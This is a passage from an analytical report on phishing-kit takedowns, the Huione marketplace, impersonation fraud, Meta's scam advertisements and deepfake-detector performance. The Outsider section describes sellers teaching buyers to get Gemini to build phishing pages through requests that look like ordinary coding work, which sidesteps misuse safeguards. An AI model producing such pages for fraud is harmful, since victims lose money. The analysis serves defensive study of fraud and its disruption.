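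*Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (Okta, 2026) reports so few attempts in March that one very active Tycoon customer could have caused that month's increase. The longer history is more useful. Okta had detected 11,199 attempts in July 2025 and 5,982 in August, and by the month before the takedown Tycoon had already lost 92% of its peak volume among Okta's customers. The takedown can't have caused that decline. The rise to 1,470 in March also doesn't show that the takedown helped Tycoon, since nobody knows how many attempts there would have been without it.

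Barracuda also counted attacks using Tycoon's three rivals. Attacks using Mamba 2FA rose from about 8 million to 15 million a month, which leaves an increase from about 3 million to 6 million for EvilProxy and Sneaky 2FA together. The three rivals gained about 10 million monthly attacks while Tycoon lost 7 million. Even if all 7 million had moved to the rivals, the other 3 million would have come from somewhere else, perhaps new customers or growth that was already under way. If the rivals were already growing quickly, far fewer than 7 million moved.

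Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* reports that Tycoon accounted for 89% of the phishing-as-a-service activity the company saw a year earlier. Just before the takedown, Tycoon accounted for 9 million of the four kits' 20 million attacks, or 45%. Like Okta's figures, these show that the service was already losing ground before the takedown.

Microsoft's data series is the longest. Its *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports 1.5 million Tycoon messages in May and 1.2 million in June, with no sign of a recovery.

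CrowdStrike's and Microsoft's findings conflict less than they seem to, because CrowdStrike's data end before the biggest fall in Microsoft's. Tycoon may well have kept working through March on surviving equipment and then lost most of its customers in April and May. *Tycoon 2FA Strikes Back*, from the security company Bridewell, says the takedown lasted only two weeks. Data ending in March could reasonably support that conclusion, but data through June would show that Tycoon had still not recovered after almost four months.

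Microsoft says in its first-quarter report that people who clicked on Tycoon links in March were much less likely to reach a working page, but CrowdStrike had as many break-ins to clean up as before. This difference is harder to explain. CrowdStrike's customers may have been unlucky or unusual, and its numbers were modest, with at least 30 suspected incidents in the first three days.

The counts also measure different things. Microsoft and Okta tracked the Tycoon brand, Barracuda tracked a technique that several brands sell, and CrowdStrike looked at the harm to victims. Nobody tracked Tycoon's customers, so the claim that they moved to rivals has not been tested directly.

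All four companies sell protection against phishing, which gives them a reason to say the danger continues. Microsoft, which led the takedown, also has a reason to say it worked. I don't expect either motive to change the raw counts, but either can influence which months a company compares.

### How many messages the takedown prevented

Microsoft describes a 92% decline since the operation began, but it measures from the average for the second half of 2025, 15.1 million messages a month. Tycoon's volume had fallen well below that before March. The monthly percentages imply about 8.7 million messages in February, which makes the fall from February to June 86%.

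The choice of baseline matters much more for the total averted. The same percentages imply 7.4 million messages in March and 5.8 million in April. Adding May and June brings the total to 15.9 million over four months.

| Expected level from March to June | Expected messages | Observed | Averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of late 2025 | 60.4 million | 15.9 million | 44.5 million |
| February's level | 34.8 million | 15.9 million | 18.9 million |
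| Continued decline at the average rate from December to February, about 19% a month | 21.4 million | 15.9 million | 5.5 million |

None of these expectations is clearly right. The decline between December and February was uneven, falling 54% in January and then rising 44% in February, so extrapolating from it is risky. Microsoft thinks the January fall may partly reflect the end of the holidays. It also mentions its own action against RedVDS, a service that many Tycoon customers used to send their emails. If that action caused the decline, the third row omits a benefit of an earlier takedown.

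If the decline would have continued even without the takedown, the takedown had no visible effect on the number of messages in March or April, and the whole benefit came in May and June. Such a delay is plausible, because customers who had paid for a month might have left when they found that fewer of their links worked, and Tycoon had lost Cloudflare's protection by late March. But over two months, something else could also have reduced the number of messages.

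The monthly totals also don't show that almost a third of March's messages arrived within three days early in the month. Daily volume for the rest of March was therefore more than 40% below February's average, compared with a fall of 15% for the month as a whole.

### Where Tycoon's customers went

On 17 March, 13 days after the takedown, a campaign sent more than 1.5 million messages to over 179,000 organisations. Microsoft thinks that a single tool or service probably sent them all. Most of the links led to Tycoon pages, but others led to Kratos (formerly Sneaky 2FA) and to a newer service called EvilTokens. At least some customers were apparently using several suppliers at once, and would have had little trouble giving one up.

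Counting brands can be misleading, because a kit that changes its name, as Sneaky 2FA did, can look like one service closing and another opening. Copies also complicate the count. Barracuda found that individual criminals were still running modified versions of Tycoon's code on their own servers, and whether to count those as Tycoon is partly a judgement call.

Some customers seem to have changed technique as well as supplier. In *device-code phishing*, the victim signs in on the real website and unknowingly approves access for the criminal's device. Okta found strong similarities between earlier Tycoon campaigns and recent device-code campaigns, including the tricks used to keep security researchers away. Barracuda independently found a device-code campaign whose code was filled with motivational comments, an odd feature of Tycoon's code. The two findings make it likely that some customers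 moved, though shared code doesn't prove it because criminals copy from each other.

The falling share of phishing sites on Tycoon's infrastructure doesn't show whether its customers moved to rivals, because the share would fall even if all of them had. Microsoft nevertheless cites it as an indication that customers did not move elsewhere on anything like their old scale.

Its figures for phishing pages behind a CAPTCHA are better evidence. Many kits use this test that the visitor is human to keep automated scanners out. Attacks of this type more than doubled in March to 11.9 million, although Tycoon hosted a shrinking share of the sites. Rivals appeared to have more than filled the gap, but by June the total had fallen to 2.2 million. If the share of sites roughly matches the share of messages, attacks through Tycoon's rivals fell from about 7 million in March to 2 million in June. Barracuda's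 growth figures date from around April, so they may reflect a temporary peak. Alternatively, the kits may have replaced the CAPTCHA with another disguise.

Other increases in 2026 could be mistaken for displacement. Emails that impersonate a boss or supplier rose by 121% in April, the month after the takedown, and fell back in May. Microsoft attributes the rise to a few very large campaigns. Malicious calls through Microsoft Teams were nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June, but they had started rising long before the takedown.

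Microsoft's total for all email phishing doesn't help either, because Tycoon's decline accounts for less than 2% of the total's fall of about 300 million messages a month between April and June.

Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) suggests that Tycoon itself became popular because of disruptions to two other services, Caffeine and RaccoonO365. The dates fit poorly for RaccoonO365, because police acted against it in September 2025, two months after Tycoon peaked in Okta's data.

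### Huione, Tudou and Xinbi

Telegram banned Huione's guarantee marketplace in May 2025. The marketplace's traders moved to Tudou Guarantee, a competitor in which Huione had bought a 30% stake in December 2024. Tudou closed in January 2026, while a third marketplace, Xinbi, grew.

When Telegram banned Huione's channels, Tudou was already open to its traders, so the time to first reappearance was close to zero for the trade as a whole. Huione had bought shares in Tudou five months earlier, in December 2024, so it kept an interest in the business it lost. The purchase looks like preparation for a ban, but companies also buy shares in competitors for ordinary reasons. Unless Huione had reason to expect trouble at the time, the purchase was more good luck than adaptation.

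Tudou's closure is harder to date than Huione's ban because trade in Tudou's public Telegram groups had effectively stopped in December 2025, as Di Girolamo found. If the trade had ended by then, an analyst who measures the fall from January will underestimate it. If traders had instead moved into private groups, the analyst may wrongly conclude that they had stopped trading.

Investigators could follow the wallets of Tudou's sellers, as they could with the buyers of scam software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 sellers received payments through Tudou and 600 of their wallets received payments through Xinbi within two months of the closure. At least 60% of the sellers would then have carried on. The true share could be higher, because a seller who opened a new wallet would look like one who had left.

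Payment totals can also overstate recovery. When a seller moves a deposit from one marketplace to another, the second marketplace receives money although nobody has bought anything. Such transfers may account for some of a successor's growth in its first weeks. Xinbi's growth would be stronger evidence of displacement if it came from Tudou's former sellers and continued after they had moved their deposits.

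### Google's suit against Lighthouse

Google has taken legal action against three services that help criminals send fraudulent text messages, mostly about unpaid road tolls or missed parcels. It sued the people behind Lighthouse, one of the three, on 12 November 2025. By the next day, the group had told customers that its cloud server had been blocked because of complaints, and asked them to be patient (The Washington Times, 2025). Google announced that Lighthouse had shut down.

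The request for patience suggests that the sellers expected to return. CyberScoop's *Google, researchers see signs that Lighthouse text scammers disrupted after lawsuit* quotes two research companies that had tracked the group. One confirmed that several domains linked to Lighthouse no longer worked. The other, Silent Push, said that all the seller's Telegram channels it followed had gone, but that many customers' websites were still running Lighthouse's code.

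Ford Merrill, a researcher at the security company SecAlliance, told Krebs on Security (2025) that the Chinese market for phishing by phone was too lucrative for a popular service to close voluntarily. He saw more promise in a court judgment, which would allow Google to ask Tencent and Alibaba, the two Chinese companies that hosted most of the phishing sites, to remove the sites or face legal action themselves. This would affect many phishing kits at once because they share hosts.

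In December Google sued another group, which it calls Darcula, over nearly 900,000 stolen card numbers, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Sues Chinese 'Darcula' Group Over Alleged Phishing Scheme* (2025). In June 2026 it sued Outsider in its first case over the misuse of its Gemini models, according to Swift's *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products* (2026).

### Outsider, which taught its buyers to use Gemini

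Outsider rented for $88 a week or $200 a month and came with more than 260 ready-made imitations of real websites. Google alleges, according to The Hacker News, that the sellers also gave buyers step-by-step instructions for getting Gemini or another AI model to code new pages, which the kit then turned into working fakes. The requests looked like ordinary programming work, such as building a page for redeeming a gift.

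This is hard for a misuse safeguard to stop because honest shops need such pages too, and the criminal part happened inside the kit, which Gemini had no access to. If Gemini had refused anyway, a buyer could have used another model or one of the templates. The instructions made the kit more flexible, but the business did not depend on them.

The FBI acted at the same time as Google. It seized domains of Outsider's main administration servers, a Shopify storefront, thousands of phishing domains and about $100,000 from payment wallets, according to CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses*. It also used one of Outsider's Telegram bots to collect information about the kit's customers. The bot that sold licences later went offline, and the operator deleted the Telegram channel.

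The $100,000 the FBI took was probably not a serious loss. More than 230 users in the main Telegram group had bought the kit. At $200 a month each, they would have paid about $46,000 a month, so the loss was roughly two months' income, or less if many of them paid by the week.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* summarises research that Group-IB published in September. Group-IB found over 700 new phishing pages within a month of the lawsuit and concluded that the operation remained active and resilient. "Active" is a fair description, since one of the new text messages, which imitated Singapore's transport authority, reached Group-IB's own team three weeks after the takedown.

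Whether Outsider was "resilient" depends on how active it was before the takedown. Group-IB had counted over 100,000 pages in the six months to May, or nearly 17,000 a month, so 700 is a fall of about 96%. But elsewhere Group-IB describes the 700 as domains, and it had found about 10,000 of those before the takedown. If the 10,000 also took six months to accumulate, the fall is only about 58%. Either way, Outsider lost more than half its activity, and the emphasis on survival rather obscures this. Group-IB may also have found fewer pages because the operators had begun to hide them better.

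There is no direct evidence that Lighthouse's customers moved to Outsider. Outsider had been running since July 2023, so it was not built as a replacement after the Lighthouse suit. Google counted 1.59 million web addresses linked to Outsider, but the count starts on 14 November 2025, two days after the suit, so it can't show whether Outsider grew when Lighthouse went down. The FBI's customer information might settle the question if investigators can match it with the names or wallets of people who had paid for Lighthouse.

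Google writes in *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* that "litigation alone won't end this" and asks Congress for new laws. It is also working with American phone companies to block the scam messages, which would hinder Outsider's customers even if they switched to another kit.

### What makes an interruption last

Tycoon and Outsider both kept running at first because taking down domains leaves the operators free and the code in circulation. CrowdStrike makes this argument about Tycoon, and says takedowns work better when police can combine them with arrests or property seizures.

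The best test of that so far is EvilTokens, one of the services Tycoon's customers may have turned to. It charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month, and its AI tools searched a victim's mailbox for the best way to make money from it. In September 2026, Microsoft took it offline with a court's permission, and British police arrested two alleged operators (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase took part in the investigation (Roberts, 2026, *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*). Both men are on bail, and Microsoft believes others may have helped run the service.

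Measuring what the arrests added would require comparing EvilTokens' next six months with Tycoon's, and the comparison would be rough because EvilTokens was smaller and more expensive. Police can also only arrest operators within their reach. Google doesn't know the real names of the people behind Outsider, who appear to be in China, and arrests there would need China's help. Even a successful prosecution might end only the brand, since customers who have copied the code can keep using it.

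Hosting seems to have mattered a good deal for Tycoon. Okta saw the operators using new hosting companies within one or two days, but they struggled to find one that hid their pages as well as Cloudflare had. By the second quarter, more than 40% of their new domains used Russia's .ru ending, and Microsoft was still describing the recovery as slow. The time to first reappearance doesn't show whether the replacement works as well as the original. The sudden closure of 007TG, which sold scam software, may have left its customers in a similar position, but nobody has measured it.

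Some thefts continue after a takedown because the criminals already have what they need. A stolen session cookie may keep working after the phishing site is gone, and even after the victim changes the password. Companies that learn of a takedown can end this access sooner by signing the affected users out of all sessions.

Switching people to passkeys could do more lasting damage to kits like Tycoon than another seizure. A *passkey* is a cryptographic key, kept on the user's phone or computer, that works only with the web address it was made for. A fake page has a different address, so the kit gets nothing useful to pass on to the real site, and its operators can't get round this by renting new servers or registering new domains. Okta and Cloudflare both recommend passkeys or similar hardware keys. Okta sells a product of this type, but the same reasoning applies to any vendor's product.

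Even so, passkeys protect only the accounts that use them, and fraudsters can concentrate on the rest. They don't protect someone who types a card number into one of Outsider's fake toll pages. They also do little against device-code phishing, because the victim signs in at the correct address and the passkey works normally. Passkeys block the method Tycoon sold, but an organisation that adopts them also needs to restrict device-code sign-ins to guard against the method EvilTokens sold.

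## How warning signs lose their value in repeated impersonation

A passkey protects people even if they don't notice that a website is fake. Most other defences against impersonation work only if people spot a warning sign, such as clumsy English, an odd shadow in a video or an unfamiliar number. Fraudsters can find out what those signs are, and many have become very easy to avoid.

### The price of avoiding a sign

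A warning sign works only while it is harder for a fraudster to avoid than for an honest person. People can usually write a correct email easily in their first language. A scammer working in a third language once had to pay an editor or leave the mistakes in, so mistakes were a reasonable clue. Language models now correct those mistakes for almost nothing, and the scammers who asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes removed a newer warning sign with a single instruction.

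For a warning sign to stay useful, avoiding it must also cost the fraudster more than it earns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better English earns a mass scammer an extra 50 cents per message. Paying an editor $3 a message isn't worthwhile, but paying one cent for a model is. If the target is a company's finance department and a better letter adds an expected $500, hiring the editor was worthwhile even before such models existed. Bad grammar was therefore always a more reliable sign of mass fraud than of an attack on a carefully chosen victim.

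When fraudulent messages no longer contain a warning sign, people who relied on that sign end up trusting them. In another invented example, 100 of every 1,000 unexpected messages are fraudulent, and 6% of the honest ones contain obvious mistakes.

| Frauds containing mistakes | Chance of fraud if the message has mistakes | Chance of fraud if it has none |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 114, or 53% | 40 of 886, or 4.5% |
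| 6% | 6 of 60, or 10% | 94 of 940, or 10% |

Both rows have the same number of frauds, but an error-free message is more than twice as likely to be fraudulent in the second row. People who still find good English reassuring are now worse off than those who never learned to treat bad English as a warning sign.

A warning sign can lose its value even when fraudsters aren't trying to defeat it. Scammers wanted better English anyway, so poor English would have faded as a clue even if no bank leaflet had ever warned customers about it.

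### Checks that need something the impostor lacks

Other checks hold up better because passing them takes something that a model can't produce, such as control of the real person's phone.

| Check | What an impostor needs to pass it | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | A language model | It is cheap to pass every time |
| Visible flaws in a video | A better generator | The impostor can also send only text or sound |
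| The name or number on the screen | A false display name or a disguised number | The target takes the label for proof |
| A question only the real person could answer | Private knowledge | Stolen messages may contain the answer |
| Calling back on a number already on file | Control of the real person's phone | The target uses a number the impostor supplied |
| A second approver | A second person to deceive | The second person relies on the first, or belongs to the fraud |

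Improvements in AI barely affect call-back checks. Calling back takes an honest caller a few minutes, but an impostor who has only a cloned voice fails however good the clone is, because the real person answers the phone.

*Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (Kapko, 2026) describes US charges against three men over a scheme that ran from July 2024 to February 2026. Prosecutors allege that the group used AI to imitate chief executives and asked accounting staff for help with a confidential transaction. The supposed chief executive then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major international firm, whom the group also impersonated. Lawyers for one defendant say he had no involvement.

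The lawyer's word added nothing because the impostor posing as the chief executive had introduced the lawyer, though an employee who spoke to both might reasonably feel that two people had confirmed the payment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fraudster can fool any one employee 10% of the time. If a second approver checks the payment separately, the fraudster fools both 1% of the time. If the second approver mostly takes the first one's word and agrees to 60% of the fraudulent payments the first approved, the fraud succeeds 6% of the time.

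Fraudsters who can't pass a check can try to stop the target from making it. In the $129 million case, employees had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they spoke to the lawyer. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) describes callers who keep victims on the phone throughout and tell them not to inform their family or bank. The FBI received nearly 61,000 complaints about impersonated officials between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion.

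A demand for secrecy is a fairly durable warning sign because a scammer who drops it risks the target calling the real chief executive. Correcting a message's grammar carries no such risk. Legitimate transactions can also be confidential, so the sign is imperfect, but a company can decide in advance that no confidentiality agreement prevents an employee from calling a number on file to check a request.

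### The impersonation of senior US officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were posing as senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. It warned about this again in December, in *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025). Two cases became public between the notices, one involving Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and the other Marco Rubio, the secretary of state.

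| | FBI, May 2025 | Wiles case, reported in May | Rubio case, mid-June | FBI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity dated from | April 2025 | A few weeks earlier | Mid-June | At least 2023 |
| People contacted | Many current or former senior officials, and their contacts | Senators, governors, business leaders | Three foreign ministers, a governor, a member of Congress | Also officials' relatives and acquaintances |
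| Means | Texts and AI voice messages | Texts and calls, with a voice that may have been AI | Signal messages and AI voicemails | Texts and AI voice messages, then an encrypted app |
| What the impostor wanted | Access to accounts | Answers about Trump and, in one case, cash | Probably information or account access | Codes, identity documents, money or introductions |

SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles* reports that the impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts in Wiles's personal phone, though the calls did not come from her number. Some people at first took the texts for official White House requests. According to The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by The Daily Wire, the impostor gave themselves away by using broken grammar, asking things about Trump that Wiles would have known, and asking one person for a cash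 transfer.

Bad grammar still exposed someone in 2025, when good grammar was easy to produce. A sign that is easy to avoid can go on exposing careless offenders for years. The questions about Trump are more interesting because a better model would not have helped the impostor with them. The impostor could find people to call in the contact list, but could not learn from it what Wiles knew.

Rubio's impostor used a Signal account with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov, according to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. A display name is only a label that the account holder types in. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of the five people. An official quoted in Lee's (2025) *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated".

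Rubio's impostor left voicemails, which don't allow a live exchange, a few weeks after the press reported that Wiles's impostor had asked the wrong questions. Rubio's impostor may have been adapting to those reports, but the FBI had described AI voice messages before either case became public, so the voicemails weren't necessarily a response to them.

Much stayed the same across the rounds. The impostors relied on a well-known person's authority, made contact by text or voice, and often tried to move the conversation to another app. Each success could also give them new targets. The FBI warned in May that impostors could use stolen contact details to pose as more people, and in December it mentioned impostors asking for a code that would let them copy the victim's contact list.

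Without a date for each incident, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the impostors changed their methods between the FBI's May and December notices or the FBI learned more about them. The May notice concentrated on malicious links that gave access to accounts. The December notice described more kinds of impersonated official, more kinds of target and a longer list of requests, including money sent to foreign banks and copies of passports. This suggests the operation was expanding, but the FBI also moved the start of the activity from April 2025 back to 2023. Some of what looks new in December may have happened before May and only come to the investigators' attention later.

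The FBI's advice hardly changed between its two notices. In both, it tells readers to look for distorted hands or feet and inaccurate shadows, although the campaign it describes used text and sound. It also recommends listening closely to tone and word choice, but concedes that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. The first tip in each notice, to find the person's number independently and call it, is much better. Krebs on Security reports that in June 2025 Senator Ron Wyden criticised the FBI for doing too little to recommend the stronger protections already built into most phones. Those protections don't depend on anyone being able to hear that a voice is fake.

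### One group or several

No public evidence shows that one group was behind all these impersonations. The State Department noted that the Rubio case resembled the earlier impersonation that the FBI had investigated, and the FBI writes of a single campaign. But the method had been public since the May notice and requires a phone, a messaging account and a voice-cloning tool, so anyone could have copied it by June. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the same group was responsible.

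FBI officials told the White House that they did not suspect a foreign country in the Wiles case, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles*. The State Department called Rubio's impostor an "unknown actor". The aims don't show whether one group was responsible either. A request for cash suggests fraud and an interest in trade policy suggests spying, but one group could do both. Shared phone numbers, devices or bank accounts would be far better evidence than a shared style, but the authorities have published no such evidence.

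The State Department separated one campaign from the rest. Beginning in April 2025, someone posing as an invented State Department official targeted the Gmail accounts of scholars, journalists and dissidents. CBS News reports that industry partners attributed the campaign to hackers associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service. Citizen Lab (2025) describes what appears to be the same campaign, in which the attacker patiently deceived Keir Giles, an expert on Russian information operations, into handing over special passwords that bypassed the second proof of identity on his accounts. Citizen Lab is more cautious about who was responsible, and Google's analysts link the attacker to the Russian service with low confidence.

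Two notices from 2026 concern a different activity, in which Russian intelligence officers pose as a messaging app's support staff. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, report in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) that the campaign had gained access to thousands of accounts. The intruders can then send messages as the account's owner. This matters more than the voice clones for anyone trying to check a request, because a message from a colleague's usual account is no longer good proof that the colleague wrote it. The agencies advise confirming through another channel.

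By June the impostors in the same campaign had begun asking for the key to the victim's saved messages as well as login codes, the agencies report in *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026). That key keeps working even if the victim opens a new account with the same number, so the change looks like a response to victims who had regained control. But the key also opens old conversations, which spies would want anyway. The change is consistent with adaptation but doesn't prove it, and it involves espionage, where an operation can be more patient than most fraudsters.

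### Celebrity investment advertisements

In another common impersonation, the victim makes first contact by clicking on an advertisement in which a famous person appears to recommend an investment. The lure has stayed much the same for years, but AI has made the endorsements easier to produce and vary, and it now supplies voices as well. In November 2026 a court sentenced a Florida man to 47 months in prison for posing as a popular streamer, partly with an AI copy of the streamer's voice, and taking about $260,000 in cryptocurrency from investors (U.S. Department of Justice, *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison*, 2026). A month earlier the FBI had warned of scams around the American midterm elections that used candidates' cloned voices, and of fake campaign investment pools (Markovic, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, 2026).

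Many groups are clearly responsible here. According to internal documents that Reuters obtained, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, believed that only about a quarter of the advertisements for scams and banned products on its platforms came from China. The Florida case involved a single defendant.

Meta's main technical defence is facial recognition. Its *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024) explains that Meta's systems must first suspect that an advertisement is a scam and that it contains a public figure at risk. They then compare the face in the advertisement with the person's profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta decides the advertisement is fraudulent, Meta blocks it.

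The face is a good thing to check because a famous face is what attracts the victim. A fraudster can easily reword the text, but altering the face enough to defeat the comparison may also spoil the advertisement. Fraudsters could still switch to a celebrity whom Meta doesn't cover, or to an invented expert. Celebrities also appear in many honest advertisements, so a match can't show whether the person agreed to be there.

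Meta reported in September 2025 that the system covered nearly 500,000 public figures and had more than doubled the number of celebrity scam advertisements it caught in testing. User reports of such advertisements, as a share of all advertisements shown, fell by 22% in the first half of the year.

That 22% fall is difficult to interpret. Meta introduced several other measures over the same period and gives no comparison group. Users also have to recognise a scam to report it, so Meta would have recorded the same fall if the number of scam advertisements had stayed the same and users had recognised 22% fewer of them. Users may also have given up reporting. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudulent messages, according to the Reuters reporting collected under The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham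 of Reuters*.

### What Reuters found inside Meta

That reporting, from November and December 2025, makes the facial-recognition figures look less impressive. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

Many of the advertisers had already aroused suspicion. Meta banned an advertiser automatically only when its systems calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged likely scammers more to advertise. The surcharge was meant to make fraud more expensive, and Meta says that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. But it deters only fraudsters whose profit is smaller than the surcharge, so the most successful ones can keep advertising. Some big spenders could collect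 more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The number of removals can rise because there is more fraud to remove.

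According to Reuters, a dedicated team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned advertisements from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. The fraudsters may not have adapted to the defence, since their old methods worked again once the team was gone. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had not ordered its closure.

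A stronger check would be to verify every advertiser's identity. A customer needed only a user account to buy most advertisements, and someone Meta had banned could open another. Reuters later reported, in an article reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), that Meta put the cost of universal verification at about $2 billion and feared losing up to 4.8% of its revenue. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation, called verification "not a silver bullet", and said that 70% of revenue now came from verified advertisers.

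Taiwan required advertiser verification. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in places with such rules. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam advertisements fell by 96% over a year. The two figures are compatible because the government also ran its own detection system and a reporting portal, and it counted only investment scams.

Meta's staff found that many of the advertisements blocked in Taiwan then ran more often in other countries. Advertisers could choose several markets at once, and when one closed, Meta's system showed their advertisements to users in the others. This displacement was automatic, so the fraudsters didn't have to notice the new rule or decide anything. Meta's analysts concluded that verification in a single country would shift the harm abroad unless the company enforced it everywhere.

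Meta had also found a way to make its performance look better. Regulators in Japan judged the company by searching for scams in its public library of advertisements. Meta's staff worked out which celebrity names and keywords people used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what looked fraudulent. Within months they were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements a week. Stone pointed out, fairly, that deleting an advertisement from the library also removes it from the platform. But Meta concentrated its deletions on the words that regulators searched for, so the searches stopped being a good sample of what users saw.

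A lawsuit filed in May 2026, *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), alleges that Meta's AI tools let scammers create thousands of versions of an advertisement with a few clicks, and that scammers could place advertisements through partners whom Meta described as trusted experts. If the first allegation is true, a filter that learns to recognise one version removes very little, because scammers can easily make more. Meta had planned to reduce the share of its revenue from banned advertising to 6% by the end of 2026.

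Facial recognition for celebrities also doesn't protect people who are trusted only by those who know them from being impersonated. In one case Reuters describes, a fraudster took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to promote cryptocurrency. A former colleague lost C$40,000. Because the account and the friendship were real, most of the usual signs made the promotion look trustworthy, but a phone call to the recruiter would have exposed the fraud on the first day. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down, and by then at least four other military colleagues had lost money.

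### False Witness

Some fraud operations seek out people who have already lost money to fraud, even though these people might be expected to recognise another scam. OpenAI's False Witness case, published in February 2026, involved a group that very probably worked from Cambodia and posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money. OpenAI banned the group's ChatGPT accounts after linking them to at least six fake law firms.

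The group used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, sometimes asking for American English or a lawyer's style. It also generated attorney registration records and bar association membership cards. It claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court and promised to charge nothing until the victim had recovered everything. That promise seems designed for people who have learned not to pay in advance. The scammers still asked for advance payment, as a 15% service fee, a deposit to activate an account or a consultation charge.

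A membership card was once mildly reassuring because forging one took some skill. Now that a model can draw the card, the useful check is the state's register of lawyers, which the scammers can't edit. OpenAI found no sign that the firms had state licences, and some of their street addresses apparently didn't exist. But the group also impersonated real attorneys, whose names would be on the register. To detect that, a victim would have to ring the attorney on a number from the register or the firm's established website.

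The group reused some of its invented attorneys at several firms. Reuse saves the scammers work, but it also gives investigators a way to connect the sites. If scammers can invent a new lawyer with a face and a career in a minute, they have little reason to reuse old ones, and investigators may lose that link.

One website imitated the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI unit where Americans report online fraud. Victims who tried to file a complaint there reached the scammers on Telegram. The FBI (2025) had already received more than 100 reports of scammers posing as IC3 staff between December 2023 and February 2025. In July 2026 it warned of AI-generated videos in which senior FBI officials appeared to send people to fake complaint sites, according to SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026). Scammers were telling the same story with more elaborate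 proof, though there is no evidence that False Witness made those videos.

The FBI's best defence here is the rule that IC3 has no social media presence. Someone who knows the rule needn't judge whether a video looks real. Impostors on social media can't comply with it without leaving the platforms they use to reach victims.

OpenAI could not verify how much the group took, though the scammers mentioned individual losses of thousands of dollars in their messages. The FBI and at least one impersonated firm had issued public warnings about the scam. OpenAI does not report whether the group changed its story after those warnings, or what it did after the ban.

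### Deepfake detectors on newer material

Detection software looks for flaws too faint for people to notice. But like people, it learns from the fakes of a particular period, and newer tools may not leave the same traces.

Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues measured the problem in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) using material that was circulating in 2024. They gathered it from social media and from submissions to a detection website. Earlier tests of detectors had mostly used older collections of fakes, many of them made in laboratories for that purpose. The new collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

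The team ran leading open-source detectors on the new material and compared the results with those on earlier benchmarks. They scored each detector by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, which left the detectors barely better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, as did open-source ones after further training on the new material, but none matched human forensic analysts.

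The size of the fall partly reflects how the team collected its material. People send a clip to a detection website when they can't tell whether it's real, so the collection probably has a larger share of difficult cases than an ordinary day's uploads. Generators and detectors have also changed since 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current product performs.

The experiment also can't show that anyone was evading the detectors. Most people who made a fake video in 2024 had presumably never heard of them. They used whichever generator was popular, and it left different traces from the ones the detectors were trained on. The improvement after retraining fits this explanation, since the new fakes evidently still had recognisable features. Other differences between laboratory clips and social media posts, such as heavy compression, background noise or an unfamiliar language,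 could also have made the detectors less accurate.

To distinguish evasion from ordinary improvements in generators, a defender needs fakes made by people with no reason to evade detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's detector catches 90% of fake videos in January, whether they come from fraudsters or parodists. By December it catches 60% of the parodies and 45% of the fraudsters' videos. The parodists aren't trying to fool the bank, so better generators probably account for a fall of about 30 points in both groups. The fraudsters' additional 15-point fall may be due to evasion, but the detector may also have driven out the fraudsters with the worst software.

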